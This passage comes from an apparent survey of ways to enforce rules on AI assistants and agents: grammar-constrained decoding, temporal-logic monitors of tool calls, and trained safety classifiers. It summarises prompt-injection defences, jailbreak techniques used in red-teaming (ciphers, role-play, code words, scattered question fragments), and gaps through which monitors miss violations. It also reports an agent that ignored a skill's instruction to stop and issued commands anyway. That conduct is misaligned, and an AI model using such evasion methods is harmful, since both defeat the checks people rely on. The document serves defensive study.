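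Next suppose the bank finds these replies too stiff and adds one production, `reply → "Note: " text`, where `text` can be any string. The model can now write "Note: your number is four four seven one" and go on to spell out the rest of the number. The decoder remains sound, since every reply still belongs to the grammar, but the grammar now allows what the bank wanted to exclude. The bank could forbid ten-digit runs inside `text`, because combining a context-free grammar with a regular expression gives another context-free grammar. But `text` would then have all the gaps of that pattern, which doesn't catch digits spelled out as words.

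In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Designers of defences against these attacks face the same choice. In one design, the model that reads untrusted material may pass only opaque labels for text, not the text itself, to the model that chooses actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that this rules out too many tasks and proposes passing values of restricted types instead.

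A grammar cannot enforce the exception for verified customers on its own. After the identity check, the login system could switch to a second grammar that permits only that customer's number. As with a pattern, enforcement would then be only as reliable as the login system.

The `refusal` line matters because a constrained decoder makes the model write something permitted, even if every permitted reply is wrong, whereas a filter that blocks a reply can leave nothing in its place. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three small models that had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None". If the grammar omits "None", the model cannot decline. Lee included it and asked 200 questions that none of the tools suited, in English and Korean. Compared with free writing, correct refusals still fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly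 rose in none. Some of that loss came from cutting answers to one line rather than from the grammar. On questions that did need a tool, the constrained models did better throughout. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may decline more reliably.

### Secure code and safe tool calls

Code is a natural place to try stricter rules because every programming language already has a grammar. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which open models with constrained decoding could beat unconstrained GPT-4 at writing code that was both secure and correct. According to the same summary, other defences often produced code that was secure but useless.

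A context-free grammar can't require a program to declare a variable before using it, because whether a name is allowed depends on what came earlier. Li and colleagues therefore rebuild parts of the grammar as the program grows, inserting the names and types available at each point. With further restrictions on the language, they could guarantee that the game scripts finish and run without errors.

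*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) goes further and enforces safety properties of C programs during generation. One property forbids dividing by a number that might be zero, so after `16 /` the decoder should permit `num` only if earlier code rules out `num == 0`. The method attaches values to each part of the grammar, such as known facts about each variable, and uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether any safe completion exists. In one generated function, the decoder allowed an array access after a line that checked the array, and blocked the same access when that line was removed.

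On 77 programming tasks, 22 to 25 percent of the prover's queries reached the five-second limit. The decoder can treat a timeout as a "no", which keeps it sound but rejects some safe code, or accept the token provisionally, since a later query might show whether it is safe. Maghera and colleagues accepted tokens provisionally in their tests, but had no way to replace one that later proved unsafe. They report examples and timings rather than the share of finished programs that were safe. Their rules also leave out a full model of memory, so the method can't rule out memory errors in general.

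Tool calls are simpler, because a rule about them is often a list of permitted values. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, which applies such lists inside a diffusion model. For each task, a policy lists the tools the agent may use and the values it may put in sensitive fields, such as the recipient of a payment. The policy comes from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Each time the model refines its draft, CoDA finds these fields and suppresses every value not on the list. It checks whole values, since a token-by-token check that allowed "Al-ice" and "B-ob" would also allow "Al-ob".

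Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain malicious instructions, with separate sets of tasks for banking, messaging, travel and office work. An automated attacker had 100 attempts per scenario to improve its wording. When people had checked and revised the policies, no attack succeeded in any of the four sets with either of the two models tested. When a language model wrote the policies unaided, attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of the banking scenarios and in none of the others. CoDA enforced both kinds of policy the same way, which suggests that the banking failures came from flaws in the policies. With the checked policies, however, the agent failed a moderate share of the banking tasks it could otherwise complete.

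The result of zero depends on the attacker wanting an action outside the permitted list. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still steer the agent among permitted actions. For example, if the user asked to pay a landlord and the policy fixes only the recipient, the attacker might change the amount. The paper also leaves open-ended rules about meaning out of scope, so CoDA could restrict who receives a message more easily than what the message implies.

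A grammar for a single call can't express rules about the order of calls, such as checking identity before opening an account record. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a grammar ensures that each call is well formed and a separate checker compares the call with the policy. If the call fails the check, the system samples another, and when it runs out of attempts it returns an error instead of a call.

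## The case for formal specifications over recorded actions

Many rules for agents concern the order of actions. An agent may have to get a customer's consent before sharing a file, or pay every valid invoice at some point after it arrives. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a finance assistant that must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. The payment alone doesn't show whether the agent broke this rule, because the authorisation would have come earlier.

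Advocates of formal specifications argue that logic suits such rules. A formula has one fixed meaning, so people who disagree about what it forbids can work out who is right. A program can also check the formula if the events are machine-readable. Tool calls already are, so nobody has to interpret a sentence to learn that the agent called `send_money`.

Formal rules can be precise enough for different programs to apply them identically. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked 483 recorded attacks from the STAC collection against five formal rules. In each attack, a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. Three existing monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 attacks. Companies are interested too. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Amazon recently added support for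 temporal policies, though how it uses them remains unclear.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

LTL describes a run as a trace, a sequence of steps. At each step, certain named propositions, such as "reveal" or "verified", are either true or false. The logic adds four operators to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or":

| Operator | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| ○*p* (next) | *p* is true at the following step. |
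| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that. |
| □*p* (always) | *p* is true now and at every later step. |
| ◇*p* (eventually) | *p* is true now or at some later step. |

The operators can be combined. With → for "implies", □(invoice → ◇paid) means that the agent pays after every invoice, whether at the next step or a thousand steps later. Engineers used such formulas long before language models. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the example of a car's seat belt warning, whose rule is that, at all times, either the speed is low or every occupied seat has its belt fastened.

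If we ignore for now which customer is involved, the bank's rule is (¬reveal U verified) ∨ □¬reveal. The second half is needed because U ("until") requires verified to happen eventually. If a caller asks about opening hours and hangs up without passing the identity check, the conversation violates the first half even though the assistant revealed nothing.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished trace

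LTL defines truth for infinite traces, but a monitor has only seen the beginning of one. The usual solution is to use the three verdicts mentioned earlier, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines exactly. The monitor gives a final verdict of "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace makes the formula true, or "violated" if every continuation makes it false. Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet determined".

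Some formulas never receive a final verdict. One example is □(invoice → ◇paid), which requires that every invoice eventually be paid. At any point, the agent could still pay every outstanding invoice, or it could receive another that it never pays. A monitor therefore never has grounds to block anything under this rule unless the operator adds a deadline.

### Progression

A monitor could find the verdict by rereading the whole trace after each event, but a technique called progression avoids this. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and then forgets the step. Write *P*(*φ*, *σ*) for the formula that remains when the old formula is *φ* and the step is *σ*. These are the main rules in Bauer and Falcone's version:

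```
P(p, σ)     = true if p is true in σ, otherwise false
P(¬φ, σ)    = ¬P(φ, σ)
P(φ ∨ ψ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∨ P(ψ, σ)
P(○φ, σ)    = φ
P(□φ, σ)    = P(φ, σ) ∧ □φ
P(◇φ, σ)    = P(φ, σ) ∨ ◇φ
P(φ U ψ, σ) = P(ψ, σ) ∨ (P(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))
```

In the last line, an "until" holds if either *ψ* is true now, which completes it, or *φ* is true now and the same "until" holds from the next step.

Three example conversations begin with a greeting, which neither reveals anything nor verifies anyone. For that step, ¬reveal U verified becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬reveal U verified)), which simplifies back to ¬reveal U verified. The □¬reveal half also stays the same, so the whole rule carries over to step 2.

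| Trace | What remains after step 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| greeting, verified, reveal | true | Satisfied |
| greeting, reveal, verified | false | Violated |
| greeting, question about opening hours | the whole rule | Not yet determined |

In the first conversation, the identity check satisfies the "until", so the later disclosure doesn't violate it. In the second, both halves of the "until" are false when the disclosure happens, and verifying the caller afterwards can't undo the violation. A monitor that sees each tool call before it runs would block this disclosure. The third conversation can end where it is without a violation.

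The result depends on what counts as a step. A single step that contains both events satisfies the formula, because "verified" is true at that step. A monitor that treats each of the assistant's turns as one step would therefore pass a turn in which the assistant revealed the number before running the check.

Amjad and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify that progression gives exactly the three verdicts defined above, provided that the monitor detects when the remaining formula has become always true or always false. Basic simplification rules don't always detect this. For example, (○*p*) ∨ (○¬*p*) is true whatever happens next, but a monitor that simplifies each part separately detects this one step late. This delay is harmless when the verdict is "satisfied", but when the verdict is "violated", the monitor may let an action run that it should have blocked. The remaining formula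 can also grow exponentially, although simplifying it after every step prevents this in most practical cases.

The alternative to progression is to convert the formula into a finite automaton in advance. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) explains that this is always possible for LTL over finite traces. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but is often small in practice. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the remaining formula stays readable and an operator can add a rule without rebuilding anything.

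An automaton can do the same job as LTL on finite traces, so LTL is no more expressive than the patterns used for word lists, and is slightly less so. A regular expression over events can require a supervisor's approval for every second transfer, but LTL can't, because it can't track whether a count is odd or even. The bank's gain over its digit pattern comes from applying the rule to events instead of characters. *Sapien* (2026) keeps regular expressions and applies them to tool calls, with a model judging some of the conditions.

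### Verifying one customer and revealing another

Suppose Ada calls the bank, passes the identity check and asks for Ben's account number. If the assistant gives it to her, the trace is "greeting, verified, reveal", the same as in the first conversation above, and the verdict is "satisfied". Each proposition is only true or false, so the trace cannot record whose identity the bank checked or whose number the assistant revealed.

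Plain LTL has no way to require that two events concern the same customer, whoever that is. The bank could give each customer a separate pair of propositions and a separate copy of the formula, which is what the small *c* in the earlier version of the rule stood for, but two million customers would need two million copies. This approach doesn't work at all for values that nobody can list in advance, such as the payees an agent will meet next month.

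Several policy languages for agents add variables to solve this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a rule that an online shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the order's owner by email. The checker gets the owner from the shop's database, since earlier calls may not have mentioned who owns the order. An impostor who knows the customer's email address would still pass, as the shop's policy allows.

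On simulated customer service tasks, the system raised policy compliance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. A checker that refuses every non-compliant call should reach 100 percent, so the change in task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

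### VIGIL

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a policy language around these needs. They wanted to enforce the rules that come with "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools that agents can load. The monitor turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a limited record of the output.

A pattern selects events by conditions on these fields, such as "the action is `delete` and the file name ends in `.csv`". A temporal form then relates patterns to each other:

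| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Absence | *A* never happens. |
| Precedence | *A* happens only after *B* has happened. |
| Response | *B* happens at some point after every *A*. |
| Bounded response | *B* happens within a fixed number of events after every *A*. |
| Resolution | The last *A* in the run also counts as *B*, or *B* follows it. |
| Until | After *A*, *C* must not happen until *B* has happened. |

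If a rule fits none of these, the writer can combine patterns using "not", "and", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point", then apply "always" to the result.

A variable can appear in both patterns of a form, which ties the two events to the same value. In simplified notation, the bank's rule becomes:

```
precedence(
  action = send_account_number, customer = x;
  action = verify_identity, status = success, customer = x
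)
```

For every disclosure, the monitor looks for an earlier successful check with the same value of `customer`. When Ada asks for Ben's number, the only check on record has `customer = Ada`, so the monitor blocks the call.

The trace is finite, so "some earlier event" expands into a finite list of alternatives. VIGIL passes the recorded facts and the expanded rule to an automatic solver, which checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, the solver returns a minimal set of contradictory conditions, which identifies the offending call. The monitor can decide an absence or precedence rule before the call runs, but it has to wait until the end of the run to decide whether an open response rule has failed.

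Skills come with rules in ordinary prose. VIGIL uses Claude Opus 4.6 only to translate these rules into its own language, and a solver then checks each run against them. Translation took 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds VIGIL needed per run on average, while the solver's check took 0.27 seconds. An operator could save the translated rules and reuse them.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule:

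| Monitor | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent and AgentSpec decide on one pending call at a time, so they could only approximate rules that depend on earlier events. On two other test sets, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was barely ahead of the next-best system, so its advantage seems to come from its use of history. Removing argument values also lowered the share of violations caught from 95.8 to 63.9 percent, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of variables from that of ordinary conditions, such as a required file name.

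The choice of test cases favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if the trace showed both the broken rule and the events responsible, and excluded ambiguous cases. The 95.8 percent thus applies to violations that a trace can show. Some false alarms came from the translation. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single meeting.

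They also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using harmless stand-ins for external commands. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, the skill told agents to stop if Databricks' command-line tool was missing or out of date. The agent's version check failed, but it issued the commands anyway.

### Do ordinary safety rules fit?

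A small set of forms is useful only if people's rules fit into it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this, using a language with seven forms: a ban on an event, "if *a*, then later *b*", the same rule with a limit on the number of steps, a chain of such responses, "until", and combinations of rules with "and" or "or". Agentproof turns each rule into a finite automaton, which it can check against a running agent or, in advance, against a map of which step can follow which in the agent's workflow.

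Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 safety policies for areas such as privacy and software deployment, drawing on outside standards including the EU's data protection regulation. All 15 fitted the seven forms.

This is weak evidence that the forms are sufficient. The same people designed the language and wrote the policies, and they made sure the policies used every form. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they were unlikely to think of requirements that didn't fit. The test shows that each form has a plausible use, but it can't show what share of a bank's rules would fit.

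The bank's rule about account numbers, for example, can't be expressed directly in the language. "Until" accepts only plain event names, so a developer can't write "not reveal", and the language has no operator for the past. The developer could tag every event except a disclosure as "harmless" and write `harmless U verified`. But the language has no variables, so the rule can't link the verified person to the account, and Ada could still get Ben's number after verifying her own identity.

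A policy can also fit a form without capturing the requirement behind it. Xavier and colleagues write the rule that software deployments need approval as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "eventually", so the approval comes after the deployment. By their definition, an agent breaks the rule only if it deploys a second time before getting approval, so a single deployment with no approval would pass. VIGIL's precedence form would require the approval to come first.

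VIGIL's evaluation is somewhat better evidence, because Li and colleagues used skills and rules that other people had written. But they looked only for rules they could check against a trace, so their study doesn't show how common such rules are either.

### What the system doesn't record

A formal rule can refer only to what the system records. VIGIL treats anything missing from its trace as something that didn't happen. In one of the violations it missed, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between the two steps, but both took place inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace.

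Kekatos and colleagues examined how often existing records contain the events that formal rules depend on. Each of their five rules requires approval before some type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They found no approvals in 6,899 recorded runs that they replayed from AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on agents used to test CoDA. In AgentDojo, the user sends the agent one message at the start, so they cannot approve anything later.

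Without approvals, the rules flagged every risky type of action. They caught 70.1 percent of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

The results improved where the record contained more detail. AgentDojo's banking runs include the payee of each transfer, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule flagged 24 percent of harmless runs instead of 44 percent, but caught 70 percent of successful attacks instead of 79.2 percent. The rates for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

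The records also had no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that the logic they used can express time limits, such as requiring a customer's consent to be less than 24 hours old.

These gaps come partly from the test sets. In τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which the agent must ask before changing anything, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contained the user's explicit permission before the change. But users gave it in ordinary sentences, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. A formal rule could use this permission only if a labeller first recognised it in the text.

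The bank has a similar problem. Its identity check is a tool call, but the assistant can reveal an account number in a reply without calling `send_account_number`. To cover such replies, the bank would need either the templates described earlier, which its own software fills in, or a labeller such as the language models Alamdari and colleagues use.

Some harms leave no sign in the sequence of tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records, and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved leaked private information, misinformation or dangerous advice, and an agent that gives dangerous advice can make exactly the same tool calls as one that gives good advice.

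## The case for classifiers trained on examples

Advocates of trained classifiers want the monitor to judge the meaning of an output directly, because dangerous advice differs from good advice in what it means. A bank employee would probably recognise a leaked account number even if it were written out in French or given as the answer to a riddle, but no word list covers every such version.

A trained classifier learns from people's judgements of individual replies. Developers collect many replies labelled "permitted" or "forbidden", and training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its scores match the labels. Nobody has to write down exactly where the boundary lies. Developers hope the classifier will also score new replies correctly, including ones phrased in ways nobody foresaw.

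Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence for this approach. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe monitors that stop Claude, Anthropic's model, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. School lessons and weapons recipes share much of the same chemistry, so a list of words would do badly here. Anthropic's 2025 announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

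### From prose to training data

The developers first write a "constitution", a set of prose categories of permitted and restricted content. The one for chemical weapons restricts acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, among other things. Its permitted categories include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. The developers then turn the prose into a monitor in four steps:

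1. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, and then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. The developers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
3. They fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads Claude's reply.
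4. They set the score above which each classifier blocks. They choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false blocks on test conversations below fixed limits.

People write the categories and use models to generate the examples, which makes a large training set easy to produce. But if the generated examples misrepresent a category, the classifier will learn the same error.

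### A score at every token

The output classifier produces a score after each token, which estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the monitor stops the stream. To train it, Sharma and colleagues minimise this loss:

```
L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_k L_BCE(y, p_k),   k = 1, ..., T
```

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the reply, *p_k* is the score after *k* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not. *L*_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p_k* for a harmful reply and −log(1 − *p_k*) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. *L*_NTP measures how well the model still predicts the next token. It is weighted by λ and acts as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. Because the loss adds up the errors after every token, the classifier learns to score unfinished replies.

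The obvious choice for *p_k* is the classifier's current score, σ(*z_k*), where *z_k* is its raw output and σ converts that into a probability. But a monitor that has stopped a reply can't take the decision back, however harmless the next tokens would have been. The cumulative maximum reflects this by using the highest score so far:

```
p_k = max σ(z_j) over all j ≤ k
```

Suppose a reply has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. The monitor stops the reply at the second token. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy part of the loss is:

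| Complete reply | Loss using current scores | Loss using the cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Harmful | 7.0 | 2.6 |

If the reply is harmless, the block was a mistake, and the cumulative maximum penalises it heavily. If the reply is harmful, the block was correct, and the low scores afterwards don't matter. Using current scores instead penalises a false block too little and penalises a correct one for the low scores that follow it.

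Training on the cumulative maximum score can become unstable because the maximum depends on only one token at a time, so only that token's score gets corrected. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with current scores and shift gradually to the cumulative maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

They also ran 10,000 attacks to check whether the monitor stops replies soon enough. When the output classifier blocked a reply, they cut the reply at the token where the classifier's score passed the threshold and had a language model judge the text the user would already have seen. The model rated that text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of all attacks.

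### Why permitted categories reduce false blocks

A classifier trained only on chemical weapons recipes and everyday conversation can separate the two by topic, so it might learn to block chemistry in general. That would work on its training examples but would also block a student's homework questions. Examples of permitted chemistry teach it a narrower boundary. The permitted examples also include harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier should block only chemical weapons content.

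Sharma and colleagues found that including examples from the permitted categories in training improved robustness to attacks by over 40 percent. These harmless examples help catch attacks because, without them, a classifier may give high scores to topics like school chemistry. It then needs a high threshold to keep false blocks within the limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false blocks by finding harmless topics that an earlier classifier blocked too often, adding them as permitted categories and retraining.

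This worked better for ordinary questions than for expert ones. The finished classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors probably came from the small classifiers' limited ability to interpret the chemistry. A professional chemist would still have had harmless questions blocked much more often than the average user.

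### The first red-teaming tests

Anthropic invited 405 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field, and they had to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if a grading model found in it at least half the detail that a model without safeguards typically gave.

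Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they write "over 3,000" hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when half the full detail was enough. When full detail was required, no report contained more than five answers, and no red teamer got more than six across all their reports. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

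The prototype was far too strict for real use: it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its successor used smaller classifiers, more training data and many more permitted categories, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training. Claude refused over 95 percent of them with the classifiers and 14 percent without. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. They were also more robust, caused fewer refusals and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that had only a prompt telling it what to flag.

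However, automated attacks don't adapt to the monitor as people do. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public test in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people did over the next two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. The test was in some ways harder on the system than real use, because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic fixed nothing during the week.

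Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the goal of the original red teaming. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

How much such a gap matters depends on what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. They assume each step succeeds 95 percent of the time with full answers and 50 percent with partial ones, and the attacker gets full answers to 60 percent of questions and partial answers to the rest. Each step then succeeds 77 percent of the time on average. They estimate that, over 50 steps, the chance of success is about five orders of magnitude lower than with an unguarded model. Over five steps, under the same assumptions, it is lower only by a factor of about three. They call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't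 account for a person noticing a failed step and asking again.

A strategy that extracts even one customer's number breaks the bank's rule, so the bank would learn little from knowing that no strategy works on every customer. It would need to know how often any attack succeeds.

### Judging a reply within its conversation

A caller could tell the bank's assistant to use fruit names for digits, with "apple" for four and "pear" for seven. The reply "apple, apple, pear" looks harmless to a classifier that sees nothing else. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers used similar codes against the earlier system, for example by having Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Others scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and told Claude to reassemble them.

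Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. An exchange classifier also suits the bank's rule better, provided the conversation includes the result of the identity check.

The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every reply. To reduce this, the researchers built a two-stage cascade, like the monitor in Anthropic's programming agent. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier. In the initial version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly a tenth of traffic, so the average compute per exchange was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier would have used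 alone.

### Probes

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Since Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A bank that rents its model through an ordinary interface couldn't use a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

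The probe needed a different loss function. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph itself is harmless. To avoid this, the new loss multiplies the cross-entropy at each token *k* by a weight:

```
w_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)
```

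Here *z_k* is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't trigger a block. The parameter τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with a raw score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident "harmful" score anywhere in a harmless reply.

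For a month, the system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without acting on them. The probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's raw score (weighted 0.55) with that of an external classifier (weighted 0.45). The combination performed better than either one alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The second stage flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it examined.

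Red teamers attacked each version, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of these with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Cost relative to earlier design | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
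| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the version with the probe in an estimated 1,736 hours. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four, but one successful attack is too few to rank it above the other two exchange-based systems. Together, the three exchange-based systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The reduction in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness.

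Participants in a bounty programme may fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists. They also found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Figures that cannot be compared

The refusal rates reported for the original and new systems measure different things, although Anthropic's 2026 announcement describes the new system's 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original's 0.38 percent. The original figure is the difference in refusals between Claude with and without classifiers in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That difference, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The new figure is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged. The two systems also enforced different rules, since the older one covered only chemical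 weapons.

The rebuilt version of the earlier design is a fairer baseline. It refused 0.073 percent of traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. This comparison is still inexact because Cunningham and colleagues measured the two systems over different periods.

The cost figures also have different baselines. The 23.7 percent is a share of the cost of running Claude, while the 3.5 percent is a share of the cost of the earlier classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the new system costs roughly 1 percent as much as running Claude Opus 4. That figure is more comparable to the 23.7 percent, although the models differ.

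The red-teaming hours aren't directly comparable either, because the campaigns used different questions, rewards and versions of Claude. The "over 3,000 hours" were spent testing a prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic, while the 0.38-point figure comes from its successor, so the two results can't be credited to one system.

### Changing the rule

The constitution's wording determines which examples the generating model writes, and training on those examples sets the weights that determine which replies the monitor stops. The input classifier also gets a short description of its task with each request, but not the list of categories. Sharma and colleagues argue that anyone can learn the intended behaviour by reading the constitution, but the actual behaviour can differ. Classifiers trained to permit chemistry teaching blocked a quarter of the GPQA chemistry questions.

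Changing the rule therefore means retraining the classifier. Suppose the bank decides that customers may name a relative who can also hear their account number. It would only have to edit a condition in a formal rule, but for a classifier it would have to generate conversations with and without this permission, retrain, set the thresholds again and test whether anything else had changed. A model that reads the policy at run time would need only a new sentence in the policy.

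Advocates reply that synthetic data makes retraining fast because nobody has to collect and label new examples by hand. Anthropic has kept revising its classifiers. When Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, it had a new classifier for the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

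*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the same model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false blocks. The model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier classifier blocked a lot of harmless biology, but the figure doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

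In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A more capable model can give a malicious user more help each time the monitor misses something, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next, even under the same policy.

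## The case for models that read the written policy

A bank that uses a trained classifier keeps its rule in both the document its lawyers approved and the classifier's weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", only examples labelled under it.

A policy-reading model receives the policy text every time it judges a reply. Advocates like this because the monitor applies the same text that people debate and approve. If the regulator objects to a sentence, the bank can change it, and the monitor will use the new wording on the next reply. The bank also needs no labelled examples to start enforcing a new rule. OpenAI recommends the approach for risks that are new or changing, for distinctions too subtle for small classifiers, for operators with too few examples to train on, and for uses where a good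 explanation matters more than speed.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

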